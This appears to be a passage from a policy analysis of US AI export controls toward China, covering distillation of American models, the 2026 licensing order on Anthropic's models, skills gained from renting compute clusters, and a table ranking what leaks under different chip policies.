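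If each exchange held 2,000 tokens (word fragments), the collection would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is far too little to replace ordinary training data, but it could be useful late in training, when developers teach a model particular skills from a much smaller number of good examples.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do distill their own models, and distillation is not in itself illegal. The dispute is over distilling another company's models without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using answers to build competing models, and fraudulent accounts would break other terms.

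It is unclear how much Chinese companies have gained from distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and none could easily separate the effect of distillation from that of better methods or more compute. The agencies' accusation and Anthropic's figures are good evidence of large-scale collection, but they don't show how much it improved any model.

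The direct remedy is to control who can use the American model. The Commerce Department briefly tried this in 2026. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner, including the company's own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the models from all its customers. The department lifted the order on June 30 after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

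*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators called this order the first use of export controls against access to a running model. The order shows that the government can act quickly against a single developer's model, but such a broad order can also cut off the developer's law-abiding customers. Closing fraudulent accounts and limiting suspicious use would disrupt those customers less.

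Chip policy has a weaker, indirect effect on distillation. A company that distills a model still needs chips to train on its answers, but far fewer than it would need to train a model from scratch, so refusing it compute makes distillation more attractive. BIS could forbid a licensed renter from training on answers taken from American models without permission, but the host would have trouble finding those answers among trillions of tokens of other text.

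### What engineers learn by running a cluster

A company also gains experience by training on thousands of chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of them. Engineers had to find the failed part, remove it from the job and restart from a saved copy without losing much work. Written instructions help, but teams get faster at these repairs with practice.

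A company that rents chips learns only part of how to run them. The host's staff replace broken chips and repair the cooling, while the renter's engineers learn to divide the model among the chips and recover from failures. If the renter uses a managed training service, the host's software also handles much of the engineers' work. A company that buys the chips has to learn all of these tasks or hire people who know how to do them.

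There is no direct evidence that Chinese engineers have gained skills on rented clusters that they could not have gained elsewhere. Large Chinese companies had such skills early on. *MegaScale*, a 2024 paper by engineers from ByteDance and Peking University, describes training a model on 12,288 Nvidia chips and automatically detecting and recovering from failures. Anyone can read the paper, including American companies. A smaller startup renting its first large cluster might learn more, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

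Experience with Nvidia chips also doesn't transfer completely to Chinese ones. DeepSeek's staff had already trained V3 on Nvidia hardware when they failed to train R2 on Huawei's. The Huawei chips themselves were probably part of the reason. The failure suggests that more practice on rented Nvidia machines would do little to solve China's hardware problems, though it would help Chinese companies with their next training run on Nvidia chips.

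### Which leaks depend on the form of access

The table ranks the leaks by how much each changes when Washington rents out computing power under conditions instead of selling the chips or refusing to do either.

| Rank | What leaks | If Washington sells the chips | If it refuses | If it rents them under conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The renter's work, to the host and its government | Very little | Nothing | Usage records, and possibly code, data and weights unless the renter encrypts them |
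| 2 | The trained model, to the excluded state | The model is there from the start | No model from these chips | The whole model or only its answers, depending on the license |
| 3 | American weights and methods, to the renter | Methods that the supplier's engineers share | Little through this channel | Some added risk, which separate machines can mostly remove |
| 4 | Skill in running clusters, to the renter's staff | The most, including work on the hardware | Only what they learn on other chips | Some, mainly in software |

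The renter's exposure to the host comes first because it hardly exists if the chips are sold or refused. If the chips are in China and report what they run, the host learns only what the reports contain, but the trained model is in China from the start, as it is after a sale. The table omits distillation of American models because it depends on access to the models, which none of these chip policies controls.

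If the ranking were by harm to the United States instead, the trained model would come first, since the renter can use it for years, copy it for the military or publish it. The compute allowed by the license limits how strong that model can be. BIS also has to decide before training starts whether the renter may download the weights, because a host that rents out whole machines can't reliably impose that condition later.
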